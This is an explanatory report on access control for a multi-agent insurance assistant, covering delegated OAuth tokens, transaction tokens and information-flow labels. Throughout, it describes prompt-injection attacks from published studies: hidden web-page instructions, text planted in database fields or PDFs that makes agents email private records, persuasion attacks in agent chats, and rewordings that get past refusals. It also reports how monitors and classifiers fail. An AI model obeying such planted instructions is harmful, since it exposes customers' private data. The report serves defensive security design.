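Both systems make searches faster, but neither replaces the permission check. Their mixed indexes still contain chunks that some users aren't allowed to read, so the software has to filter these out. A company that adopted HoneyBee and dropped the filter because it assumed its indexes were now separate would leak data.

A simpler design would be enough for the insurer. Its customers' private chunks don't overlap, so 500 separate collections of 20 chunks would take no more space than the original 10,000. Adding an index of all 12,000 chunks for claims staff would bring the total to 22,000, about 1.8 times the present store, but the extra memory hardly matters for a store this small.

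Managing 500 collections takes more work. In a talk for the MLOps Community's *Securing the Agent* (2026), Arceo said that a separate table for each tenant becomes expensive as the number of tenants grows, and that labelling rows with a tenant number is easier. Two databases would give the insurer most of the security benefit. One would hold the 10,000 private chunks, with row-level security, and serve the public router. The other would hold all 12,000 and accept connections only from the program that claims staff use. A mistake in the public database's rules could then expose customers' files to other customers, but not the 2,000 staff notes, which that database wouldn't contain.

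### When the filter sees only the router

All these designs depend on identifying whose permissions to apply. In Arceo and Narsing's test, each tenant had its own token. If the insurer's filter uses the router's service credential, the user u in the formula is the router, which is allowed to read all 12,000 chunks. P(u, d) is then "permit" for every chunk, and the search returns the most relevant ones, just as it would without a filter.

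A company could set this up without noticing. According to *Configuring a "Stack"* in OGX's documentation, an access rule can name a service account as the party it applies to. If the company writes no rules, every user can access whatever the configuration file defines, but anything created later is accessible only to the user who created it. If the router uploaded customers' documents with its own credential, OGX would record the router as the owner of all of them, and an "owners only" rule would give it access to every customer's file.

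Separate indexes have the same weakness if the router can choose which one to open, since each search would look perfectly legitimate.

To protect customers from a seized router, the filter has to take u from a delegated token instead. The analyst would then apply customer 217's rights to customer 217's question and search 20 chunks. But *Protection Is Not One Event* points out that blocking unauthorized retrieval does not limit what authorized users take. An attacker with a claims handler's stolen session could still copy the entire store through a series of permitted answers.

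## Proving which user is asking: OAuth token exchange

A retrieval filter can protect customers from each other only if an attacker can't choose the customer number it uses. Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show what happens otherwise. A patient logs in to a website and asks a chatbot about their records. The chatbot's model can call a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's history.

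The researchers logged in as patient 1. The first system prompt set no limits, so they got another patient's history by asking for it by number. They then added a sentence to the prompt restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. But when they sent the assistant a web page about a diabetes study with an instruction hidden in it, the assistant disclosed patient 2's record.

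Quarkslab then fixed the tool so that it compares the requested patient number with the one in the login session and refuses the request if they differ. A shorter version of the fix doesn't take a patient number as input and always uses the session's. After the fix, the hidden instruction failed even with the weaker prompt. The fix doesn't depend on the model, because the login session determines whose record the tool will open. The test used Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, and a current model might well have ignored such a crude trick even without the fix.

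The tool could read the login session because it ran inside the web application that had logged the patient in. The insurer's analyst runs on a different machine, and only the router has a session with customer 217. An attacker who takes over the router can send any customer number, so the analyst needs a delegated token from the login service.

### Exchanging a login for a token

OAuth is a standard that lets an application act for a user without having the user's password, such as when someone allows an app to read their online calendar. An authorization server issues tokens, and other services accept them as evidence of what the application may do. At the insurer, the login service would be the authorization server.

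In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, added a way to trade one token for another. The standard, known as RFC 8693, covers the case where one service has to call another on a user's behalf. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify the messages. When customer 217 asks about a burst pipe, the exchange could work like this:

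1. Customer 217 logs in on the login service's own page. The service gives the router a login token that identifies the customer and lists the router as a program that may act for them.
2. The router's model chooses a coverage check. The router's code then asks the login service for a token that the analyst will accept. It sends the customer's login token (the subject token) and a token identifying the router (the actor token), and specifies the analyst as the destination and a coverage check as the purpose.
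3. The login service authenticates the router, checks that both tokens are valid, and checks that the router may act for this customer.
4. The login service signs a new token and returns it to the router.
5. The router's code sends the new token to the analyst with the typed request.
6. The analyst checks the token and gives the customer number in it to the retrieval filter.

The new token is a delegated token. For this question, it would contain:

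| Field | Value | What the analyst does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The insurer's login service | Checks the signature with this service's public key |
| Subject | Customer 217 | Limits the search to this customer's 20 chunks |
| Actor | The public router | Checks that the router may make this kind of request |
| Audience | The analyst | Rejects the token if it is for another service |
| Scope | Check coverage | Rejects any other kind of request |
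| Issued | 10:00:00 | Records it in the log |
| Expiry | 10:01:00 | Rejects the token after this time |

The one-minute lifetime follows an example in the standard. Since the analyst now gets the customer number from the token, the insurer can also delete the customer field from its typed requests, a change equivalent to Quarkslab's shorter fix.

The login service signs tokens with a private key, and the analyst checks them with the matching public key. Neither agent can create or alter a token. This holds only if the signing key stays out of the router, as Donno and colleagues' reimbursement test showed.

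A company can follow RFC 8693 and still build a weak system, because the standard makes the actor token and the scope optional and lets each company decide whether the router must authenticate. Jones and colleagues warn that without this authentication, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If customer 217 logs out, the analyst's token may keep working until it expires, which is a good reason to give it a lifetime of a minute instead of an hour.

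The model should not have access to the tokens, because the router may be hijacked. The code has to pick the login token for the session in which the message arrived. If the model could fill in a session number, customer 217 might get it to use another logged-in customer's token, which would repeat the mistake in Quarkslab's original tool. Bu (2026), commenting on an IETF mailing list, recommends the same separation between the component that uses credentials and a planner that prompt injection might confuse.

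### Delegation and impersonation

The exchange in the example is delegation, because the new token identifies both the customer and the router. If the router sends no actor token, the standard calls the exchange impersonation. The new token then identifies only customer 217, so the analyst can't distinguish the router from the customer.

The retrieval filter limits the search to 20 chunks with either a delegation or an impersonation token, but only the delegation token has an actor field that identifies the router. The insurer can use this field to write rules about the router, such as a ban on acting for claims staff. If staff discover a break-in, they can make the analyst reject every token with the router as its actor, while customers who use a separate phone app carry on as normal. Investigators can also see later which searches came through the router. The insurer should therefore require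 delegation.

The actor field is less useful in longer chains. Suppose the analyst passes a customer's letter to a translation agent. The token for that step would list the analyst as the current actor and, nested inside it, the router as an earlier one. Under RFC 8693, the translation agent may base its access decision on the current actor but not on earlier ones, which are informational only. So if the insurer wants stricter treatment for requests that started at the public router, the login service has to reduce the token's scope.

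Two proposals aim to improve OAuth token exchange. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for checking a whole chain of actors, and propose six ways to do it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to describe agents as actors across different types of token. Neither problem needs to delay the insurer, because it has only one router, one analyst and one login service.

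### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

With token exchange, an agent must get a narrower token from the login service to pass on fewer rights. Macaroons, a design that Google researchers published in 2014, let an agent narrow a token without contacting that service.

A macaroon is a list of conditions followed by a short code. The login service has a secret key K and a function H that turns a key and some text into a code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The service computes the first code, and each new condition produces the next:

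s₀ = H(K, "customer 217")

s₁ = H(s₀, "home policy only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "before 10:01")

Each holder receives the text and only the latest code. An agent that has s₁ can add the time limit by using s₁ as the key to compute s₂. The next agent receives only s₂, so it can't remove the time limit, because that would require s₁. Whoever checks the macaroon uses K to recompute the codes from the beginning and tests every condition.

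This would have stopped the added approval right that got through in Donno and colleagues' test, if the token expressed rights as conditions. But whoever checks a macaroon must know K, so if the analyst did the checking, anyone who broke into the analyst could create a macaroon for any customer. Ordinary signed tokens avoid this problem because the analyst has only a public key.

Narrowing a token also doesn't protect against the agent that narrows it. An attacker who takes over the router gets the original, broader token, so the login service has to issue narrow tokens from the start. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) proposes doing this with token exchange, combined with tokens that work only for the holder of a particular key.

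### The rule against passing tokens through

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, forbids the router from skipping the exchange and forwarding customer 217's login token to the analyst. A server must check that each token it receives was issued for it. PolicyLayer's *What is Token Passthrough?* explains that a server that calls another service must get a separate token for that call.

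The rule protects the insurer against two attacks. If the analyst received login tokens, an attacker who broke into it could use them wherever the insurer accepts them. If the analyst accepted tokens meant for other services, an attacker could steal a token from, say, the insurer's customer survey and use it to read someone's medical reports.

Using the protocol doesn't guarantee any of this, however. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from an earlier version of the protocol, made authorization optional. Under it, servers that run as local programs were supposed to take their credentials from their environment, meaning the settings of the machine they run on. In practice this is often one fixed credential for every user. An analyst set up this way could follow the protocol and still search all 12,000 chunks for anyone.

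Large companies also have trouble seeing which agents hold tokens. SC Media's *No more blind trust* describes an official extension to the protocol that sends each connection through the company's own identity provider, where administrators can restrict and log it. Okta, which sells identity services and promotes the extension, lists 25 early adopters.

### Transaction tokens and the unfinished standards

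The IETF is working on a token for long chains of internal services. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a central service that issues one short-lived token per transaction, which each internal service passes on unchanged. The token identifies the user and the program that requested it, and can include details of the request that later services can't alter. At the insurer, these details could be "home" and "escape of water".

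A transaction token's audience is the company's whole internal system, so each service is an intended recipient, and forwarding the token is not the passthrough that the Model Context Protocol forbids. However, an attacker who captures the token can try it on any internal service, while the insurer's exchanged token works only at the analyst. With only two agents, the exchanged token is the safer choice, and sharing one token would save little.

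The transaction token specification was nearly finished in late 2026. The working group had reached consensus on the draft by August, and a proposed charter (IETF, 2026) set a December date for submitting it to the steering group that approves standards. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) reports that the steering group has already approved a related specification for passing a user's identity between organisations. The insurer would need that related specification if another company ran the analyst.

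Work specific to agents is at an earlier stage. By September, an IETF group had adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) and continued it under another name. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would keep a token's user and original actor fixed as it passes from agent to agent, but this is one person's proposal and was due to expire on 23 November.

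The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that George Fletcher, one of the transaction-token designers, found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, more than he could process. Fletcher also argued that agents need something more capable than RFC 8693's subject and actor fields. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that a proposal doesn't become a standard just because the working group discusses it. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST was still looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents and establishing delegation.

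A company with one login service doesn't have to wait for these drafts, since RFC 8693 already covers a router that calls an analyst.

### Twelve customers and a seized router

Suppose an attacker seizes the router while 12 customers are logged in. The attacker gets 12 login tokens and the router's own credentials, and can exchange them for valid analyst tokens. These open

12 × 20 = 240

private chunks, or 2.4% of the 10,000. With the old service credential, the attacker could reach all 10,000, plus the staff notes. The other 488 customers are safe for the moment because the router has no token for them. An impersonation attack like BodySnatcher would fail too, since a customer number without a signed token opens nothing.

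The one-minute expiry makes little difference to this attacker. At five chunks per request, 240 chunks take as few as 48 requests, which a program can send in seconds. If the analyst's token expires, the attacker can get another by exchanging the login token again, so the login token's lifetime matters more.

Until the attacker is noticed, the loss grows by 20 chunks for each additional customer who logs in, reaching 4,000 after 200 customers. A "stay signed in" option could make the loss much worse, because developers might support it by storing long-lived refresh tokens, which an application uses to get new login tokens after the old ones expire. If the router stored refresh tokens for 300 customers, a break-in would expose 6,000 chunks immediately, even with only 12 people online. The insurer should store these tokens outside the router or not offer the option.

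It also has to stop accepting the old service credential entirely. Developers often keep an old login method in case the new one fails. If the analyst still accepts the old credential, an attacker who has it can again reach all 10,000 private chunks.

### Why a key in the router does not help

An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who has a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues) describes a way to tie a token to one sender. The sender creates a private key and a matching public key. The login service puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token, and the sender uses the private key to sign a fresh proof for each request. The analyst rejects any request whose proof doesn't match the token.

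Then someone who finds a token in a log file or a backup can't use it. Transaction tokens don't have this protection by themselves. Tulshibagwale and colleagues rely mainly on short lifetimes and forbid services from logging complete tokens. A service can also reject reused tokens, but this is hard when several copies of the service run without a shared record of the tokens they have seen.

None of this stops an attacker who has seized the router, because the private key is there too. The attacker can sign valid proofs and still get the 240 chunks. Keeping the key in a hardware module that never releases it would help only once the insurer had shut the attacker out. Until then, the attacker could have the module sign proofs. After that, any tokens they had copied would be useless because they couldn't get new proofs signed.

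### Moving the key to the customer's device

Key binding becomes more useful if the customer's phone has the key. The insurer's app could get the analyst's token directly from the login service and bind it to a key that never leaves the phone. A seized router would then have no login tokens to exchange and no way to sign proofs.

If the phone sends its token and proof through the router, the attacker can still change the question, because the proof covers the address of the request but not its content. The analyst can limit the damage by accepting each proof only once. If 12 customers each send one message, the attacker can then make 12 searches and retrieve at most 12 × 5 = 60 chunks.

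To prevent the substitution, the customer's side has to approve the actual request. DeCock describes an early IETF draft that could do this. When an agent requests a sensitive operation, the service replies with a signed description of it, which the agent can't alter without invalidating the signature. The agent passes the description to the user's app, which sends it to the authorization server. Once the right person has approved, the server issues a token for that operation alone.

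DeCock's example is a $5,000 transfer, which is worth asking the user to confirm. Customers would soon tire of approving every question about their claims, so the insurer could require confirmation only for medical reports and payment details.

Alternatively, the phone could send the finished request directly to the analyst and receive the answer directly. A seized router would then get no private chunks from this exchange. But the analyst would have to accept connections from the internet, which the two-agent design was meant to avoid. A small gateway that accepts only valid tokens and the 75 typed requests would reduce this risk, though it would add maintenance work.

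| Design | Private chunks exposed when an attacker seizes the router |
|---|---|
| Service credential | 10,000 |
| Login tokens in the router, 12 customers logged in | 240 |
| Token and key on the phone, one message from each of 12 customers through the router | Up to 60 |
| Token and key on the phone, direct connection to the analyst | 0 |

The last two rows assume that customers get the app from somewhere other than the router. If the router supplied the app as a web page, the attacker could change the page's code so that it used the customer's key to ask the attacker's questions.

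Another reason websites are harder to protect than phone apps is that attackers can steal tokens more easily from a browser. The IETF's guidance for browser applications, which DeCock reports has now gone forward for publication, recommends keeping tokens on a server paired with the page instead. If the insurer used its router as that server, a seizure of the router would again expose all 12 login tokens. A separate server with no language model would be better. A seized router might still be able to send it requests for the customers who are online, but couldn't copy their tokens.

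### Visitors and jobs without a user token

Many visitors to the insurer's website are not logged in, so the router has no login token to exchange. They mostly want general information, such as whether home insurance normally covers burst pipes. The router can answer these questions from a separate collection of public brochures without contacting the analyst. If a visitor asks about their own policy, the router should send them to the login page, even if they type in the correct policy number.

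In October 2026, Meta and Sierra announced a protocol for personal AI agents that makes a similar division. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* reports that an agent can start as a guest, which may be enough to check a returns policy, and that the customer signs in for tasks that need account access.

The analyst's code should also return no chunks when the customer number is missing. A developer might instead write a filter that applies the customer number if there is one and otherwise searches everything, which would give an anonymous visitor access to more records than any customer. For a similar case, the transaction-token draft requires a service to refuse the request if it can't determine the rights attached to a token, rather than treat those rights as unlimited.

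Background jobs are harder to handle because they need private records. For example, a program might send renewal reminders every night while customers are asleep. The draft lets such a program request a token for itself or on behalf of a particular user. The program may identify the user in a statement it signs itself, or even in an unsigned one. The token service must then rely solely on the program's claim about which customer the request concerns.

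This would undo the protection if the router could use it, because an attacker who controlled the router could request a token for each of the 500 customers and reach all 10,000 private chunks. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let the token service decide which programs can obtain which tokens, but leave the policy to each company. The insurer should accept these statements only from the reminder program, and run that program on an internal machine that receives no messages from customers. If each customer's renewal date is in one chunk, the reminder program's token needs to cover only 500 chunks.

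A customer may start a job that finishes after they log out, such as a three-day claim assessment. RFC 8693 allows a refresh token for work that continues in the user's absence. The assessment program should hold this token, which should give access to only that claim. If the router held it, the customer's records would be exposed for three days after the customer closed the page.

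## Instructions planted in data that a privileged user reads: the OMNI-LEAK experiment

A delegated token proves which user is asking, but not who wrote the text that an agent reads while answering. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in stored data, without attacking the tokens, and wait for someone with wider rights to ask a question. Costello's two-ticket test showed that this can work on a commercial platform, but not how often. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks succeed in a system that gives its database agent only the current user's rights.

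### A sound access rule and a way around it

The test system answered questions about a company's employees. An orchestrator took the user's question and passed work to two other agents. The database agent turned questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the notification agent sent emails. A public table held details such as each employee's department, and a private table held Social Security numbers. When an ordinary user was logged in, the database agent couldn't open the private table or even find out that it existed.

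A direct attack by an ordinary user fails in this system because no agent in that session can reach the private table, even if the attack manipulates the models. Naik and colleagues instead put instructions in the department field of the public table. When a privileged user asked a harmless question about departments, the database agent read the planted text along with the data. If the attack worked, the agent used the privileged user's rights to fetch the Social Security numbers, then returned them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator treated this as part of the task, and the notification agent sent the email. ForcedLeak followed the same pattern, with instructions planted through a web form and triggered by an employee's question.

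The researchers wrote 10 attacks, each in two versions. In the explicit version, the attacker knew the names of the private table and its columns. In the implicit version, which is more realistic, the attacker didn't. The databases had 5, 20 or 100 employees, and the researchers asked five harmless questions, repeating each combination 10 times. For each of five models, this came to

10 attacks × 2 versions × 3 databases × 5 questions × 10 repeats = 3,000 runs

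A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's exact address. Sending them to a wrong address counted as a failure, so the results slightly understate how often data left the company.

### How often it worked

Naik and colleagues report the expected number of questions per successful attack, which is the number of runs divided by the number of successes. The ranges below cover the three database sizes. The last two columns come from a variant with no notification agent, where the attacker tried to get the numbers copied into the public table.

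| Model | Email, explicit | Email, implicit | Copying, explicit | Copying, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 | 4 | 8–13 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 9–17 | 14–20 | 3–4 | 24–62 |
| gpt-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 | 8–10 | 42–63 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, otherwise no successes | No successes | 16–100 | 225–500 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | No successes | No successes | 9–12 | 78–500 |

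For gpt-4.1-mini, the paper elsewhere gives 13 instead of 9 for the largest database, but this doesn't change the overall result. Hiding the table names made the email attacks on gpt-4.1 succeed only two or three times less often, so secrecy about the database's structure is a weak defence. The size of the database had little effect on how often an attack worked, but one success exposed more in a larger database. The database agent could write a query for the whole column, so the attacker got all 5, 20 or 100 numbers.

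In the email tests, claude-sonnet-4 withstood all 3,000 runs and often pointed out that the planted text looked suspicious. In the copying variant, it leaked about once in every 10 questions when the attacker knew the table names. Naik and colleagues hypothesise that its training may have taught it to recognise phishing, which often involves an unfamiliar email address. The difference between the two results is a good reason not to rely on a model's score against one kind of theft when the attacker can choose another.

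A hard limit would have been more dependable here than a better model. The database agent only had to answer questions, so it didn't need permission to change any table. With a read-only account, it couldn't have copied the numbers, whatever instructions were planted. Similarly, if code had restricted the notification agent to emailing company addresses, the outside address would have received nothing.

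Putting an orchestrator in front of the database agent didn't reliably help either. In the implicit copying attacks, gpt-4.1 leaked once in 167 to 250 questions when the user spoke to the database agent directly, and once in 42 to 63 when an orchestrator sat between them. For gemini-2.5-flash, the orchestrator made leaks slightly less frequent in the larger databases. An organisation that has tested its database agent alone would need to test it again with the orchestrator in place.

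### The five-day estimate

Naik and colleagues warn that low success rates can mislead. They estimate that at a rate of 1 in 500, a company of 100 people could leak sensitive data within five days. This assumes that each person asks one question a day:

100 people × 1 question × 5 days = 500 questions

One leak is then the expected number, but a leak within five days isn't certain. If each question has an independent 1-in-500 chance, the probability of at least one leak is

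1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

It would take about 1,500 questions, or 15 days, to reach 95%.

The estimate also assumes that all 100 people can read the private table and that every question retrieves the planted row. The second assumption fits the experiment, where all five questions were about departments, but most companies would have fewer privileged users and more varied questions. If only 10 employees could read the private table and one in five of their questions retrieved the planted row, there would be two relevant questions a day, and reaching 500 would take 250 days.

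However, 1 in 500 is near the bottom of the measured range. Naik and colleagues say that a leak could happen within minutes with a weaker model or at a larger company. gpt-4.1-mini leaked on roughly one question in seven. At that rate, with 100 questions spread over an eight-hour day, the first leak would come after about 34 minutes on average, if every question could trigger one.

The insurer could be somewhere in between. Suppose its claims handlers ask 500 questions a day, and a planted claim description is among the five chunks returned for one question in 50. The analyst's model would read the planted text 10 times a day. If one reading in 500 causes a leak, the expected wait is 50 working days. If one in 7 does, it is less than one day. The attacker does nothing during this time, so no repeated chat messages could trigger an alarm. Finding and removing the planted chunk early is therefore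 more useful than blocking the customer who wrote it.

### Which agent needs the stronger model

Naik and colleagues' results suggest that, against planted instructions, a company with a limited budget is better off putting its most resistant model in the analyst and a cheaper one in the public-facing orchestrator. When claude-sonnet-4 was the orchestrator and gpt-4.1-mini ran the other agents, an attack succeeded once in 6 to 16 questions. With the models swapped, no attack succeeded in four of the six settings, and the other two needed 84 and 250 questions.

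The weaker database agent paraphrased the planted instructions before passing them on, which removed the signs that might have made claude-sonnet-4 suspicious. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes the same effect on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. An attacker told one agent to act as another's "onboarding buddy" and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, which contained no trace of the attacker, and the second agent disclosed its owner's medical schedule and emergency contact.

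The first agent to read planted text can also stop it. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique marker in planted instructions and tracked it as one agent summarised a web page for another. With Claude Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5 writing the summary, the marker got through in none of 40 runs. It got through in 3 of 20 with GPT-5-mini, and in all 16 with GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek Chat. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with the mixed-model test.

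At the insurer, the analyst is the first agent to read the stored chunks, so it should have the model that best resists planted instructions. The router's model still matters because the router is the first to read what customers type.

### Newer models

All five models in the OMNI-LEAK test date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a new system would leak. Models still differ widely in more recent tests of groups of agents.

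Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmLeak*, tested five open-weight models in simulated office group chats. The agent under attack could look up a confidential record, and its instructions forbade it to post any of five protected fields. The attacker posed as a colleague and couldn't open that record, because each lookup returned only the caller's own. The attacker had to persuade the agent to post the information:

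| Model under attack | Runs in which a single attacker obtained at least one protected field |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% |

Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is a 2026 model, so newer models are not necessarily resistant. GLM 5.2 leaked in only one of 168 runs, but it looked up protected data in 64.3% of them, so its good result depended on withholding what it had already read. At that leak rate of about 0.6% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 115 independent attempts. Muse Glimmer had no leaks in 336 runs, including those with several attackers, but that result is still compatible with a true leak rate of about 1%.

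This test measured persuasion in a live conversation rather than instructions planted in data, so its rates don't replace those Naik and colleagues reported. But both experiments showed the same design problem. The access rule correctly stopped the attacker from reading the record, but the attacker got the contents through an agent that was allowed to read it.

On Microsoft Research's platform, which ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, a single message passed through all six agents in a test group and collected private data from each. Microsoft contrasts GPT-5's trouble in such networks with an earlier marketplace test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection. Both the models and the tasks differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the network.

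### What the user's rights limit

User-based access control, such as the insurer's retrieval filter with a delegated token, stops a customer who hijacks the router from reading other customers' files. It also keeps text planted by customer 340 out of customer 217's session, because customer 217's searches never return customer 340's chunks.

It doesn't stop text written by one person from directing an agent that works with another person's rights. At the insurer, the limit on a planted instruction therefore depends on who asks the question:

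| Where customer 217 puts the instructions | Who asks the question | Chunks the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Customer 217 | 20 |
| Claim description | Customer 217 | 20 |
| Claim description | A claims handler | 12,000 |

The number of those 12,000 chunks that a single question exposes depends on whether the model or the analyst's code controls the search. The database agent in OMNI-LEAK chose its own queries, so planted text could direct it to the private table. If the analyst's code runs exactly one search before the model reads anything, the planted text cannot affect that search, and the attacker can get at most the other four chunks it returned. If the model may run up to 10 further searches, the attacker could get another 50 chunks per question.

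The insurer can also limit a claims handler's rights to what each task requires. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a 2026 survey of privacy in AI agents, recommends this for agents with overly broad permissions. When a handler opens customer 217's claim, the login service could issue a token for only that customer's 20 chunks. Instructions planted in the claim could then expose only what customer 217 can already read.

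Comparing claims across customers still needs a wide search. For those questions, the insurer could leave out chunks written by customers or other outsiders. If these make up 5 of each customer's 20 private chunks, the search would skip 500 × 5 = 2,500 of the 12,000 chunks and cover the other 9,500, including the 2,000 staff notes. Handlers would get worse answers about how customers described their losses, but text typed into a claim form couldn't direct a search of the whole store. The insurer would need a reliable record of who wrote each chunk, and a staff summary of a customer's letter could still repeat instructions planted in the letter.

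### Screening stored text

Naik and colleagues conclude that access control isn't enough and that companies also need to screen and monitor the data people enter. They recommend a filter or monitor at every step between agents, with immediate alerts to a person, but they didn't test any of these measures.

Screening works best on fields that don't need free text. In OMNI-LEAK, the instructions were planted in a department name. A company has a fixed list of departments, and a form that accepted only those names would have rejected all 10 attacks without any model having to recognise them. The insurer could restrict policy types, dates and causes of loss in the same way.

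Claim descriptions need free text, so the insurer would have to rely on a classifier. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, checks on everything entering or leaving an agent cut the success rate of injections in documents and other tool results from 43% to 9.5%. The classifier had a false positive rate of 2.3%, which would mean about 23 needless reviews for every 1,000 harmless claim descriptions. That workload is acceptable, but the remaining risk is considerable. If each attempt had an independent 9.5% chance of success, a customer who planted 10 descriptions would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

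The real figure could be higher, because these tests used a fixed set of attacks against models from 2024. An attacker who knows about the screening can reword the text. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found that gpt-4o refused every openly worded request to leak a secret but always complied with the most effective rewordings, which made the leak look like a routine technical step.

Screening also has to cover every way into the store. Each of the four defensive set-ups Wang tested failed on at least one route. One filter checked what agents wrote to their shared memory, so it missed text that was already there when the agents started. The insurer would have the same gap if it screened new claims but not its existing 12,000 chunks. In a small follow-up test, Wang found that instructions planted in a PDF as white text on a white page worked at least as well as visible ones. The insurer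 should therefore screen the text its software extracts from an uploaded invoice, not the page as a person would see it.

A planted chunk may remain in the store for weeks before it does any damage, whereas a chat message may do its damage within seconds. This delay helps the insurer, which can rescan the store whenever it gets a better classifier.

### Monitoring messages between agents

Malicious instructions are harder to detect in the messages between agents, as the mixed-model test showed, because an agent may already have reworded them. The stolen data is often easier to recognise. Social Security numbers have a fixed format, so simple code could detect 100 of them in the reply to a question about Mark's department. For medical reports, which have no fixed format, the insurer would need a detector that can interpret the text.

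*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) tested a filter that detects protected information in a message and then checks whether the recipient may have it. The information reached unauthorised recipients in 96.7% of cases without the filter and 29.25% with it. Removing all detected information, whoever the recipient was, lowered the rate to 28.3% but let through only 20.5% of permitted disclosures, compared with 94.1% for the filter. Of the remaining leaks, 95.5% occurred because the detector missed the information. These were ordinary exchanges with no attacker, so someone deliberately disguising the data would probably get more of it past the filter.

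It also matters where such a filter is placed. In OMNI-LEAK, the database agent and the orchestrator were both working for a privileged user, so a check on whether that user was allowed to have the numbers would have passed. The first unauthorised recipient was the outside email address, so the filter would have had to check the notification agent's outgoing email.

Monitoring the pattern of messages is another option. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a monitor that compared messages with the expected workflow caught 84% of attacks that manipulated the orchestrator. But used alone, it reduced the success of injections in documents and tool results only from 43% to 38%. The theft in OMNI-LEAK used the system's normal routes, so a list of permitted connections wouldn't have caught it. Code that held any email the user hadn't asked for would do better, since none of the five test questions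 called for an email.

Alerts to staff mainly help limit repeated losses. Wang found that measuring how far an agent had strayed from its task gave no warning before the harmful step. After that step, matching the words in outgoing messages with earlier search results identified the source of the injection in all 22 compromised runs Wang examined. With similar logs, the insurer could find and delete the planted chunk before the next claims handler's question retrieved it. To stop the first email as well, the system could label the confidential data with who may read it and check those labels before sending anything.

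## Tracking who may read each answer: CaMeL and FIDES

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with who may read it, copies the label onto everything computed from that data, and checks it before anything leaves the system. Ordinary access control only decides whether an agent may open a record and doesn't follow the data afterwards, which is why *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares it to a gate. In the OMNI-LEAK experiment, the database agent was allowed to open the private table for a privileged user, and no rule covered where the numbers went next.

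### Readers and trust

A label has two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read a value. The integrity part marks the value as trusted if no outsider could have influenced it, and untrusted otherwise. Both ideas come from decades-old computer security research, which *SPA* (2026) adapts to agents that keep working across several requests.

When software combines two values, the result is trusted only if both of them were, and only the people who could read both may read it:

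readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya containing early sales figures, then an email from Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet. Only people allowed to read both emails may read a reply based on both ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so the assistant can't send that reply to Marco without asking Alex.

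*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out two rules that code can check before an agent acts. Under the reader rule, the agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Under the trust rule, it may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision.

### Ana's letter and Ben's session

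Ana is the insurer's customer 340, and Ben is customer 217. Ana's chunks have the readers {Ana, staff}, Ben's have {Ben, staff}, and the internal notes have {staff}.

Ben asks about a burst pipe, and because of a bug in the retrieval filter, the search returns Ana's letter. Only {Ana, staff} may read an answer drawn from that letter. The session is Ben's, so the analyst's code blocks the answer. If the model also used a clause from Ben's policy, the permitted readers are {Ana, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}, and the code still blocks it. Ben loses the whole answer even if only one word came from the letter, because the code can't determine which chunks the model used.

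Suppose Ben has planted instructions in a claim description, and a claims handler asks the analyst about similar claims. The handler may read everything, so the retrieval filter correctly lets all five chunks through. The planted text gets the model to request an email to an outside address. The results came from several customers' files, so only staff may read them, and the reader rule stops the email. The trust rule would stop it too, because the model requested it after reading a customer's text.

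| Sources of the text | Who may read it | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's policy | Ben, staff | Ben | Released |
| Ana's letter | Ana, staff | Ben | Refused |
| Ana's letter and Ben's policy | Staff | Ben | Refused |
| Several customers' claims | Staff | Claims handler | Released |
| Several customers' claims | Staff | Outside address | Refused |

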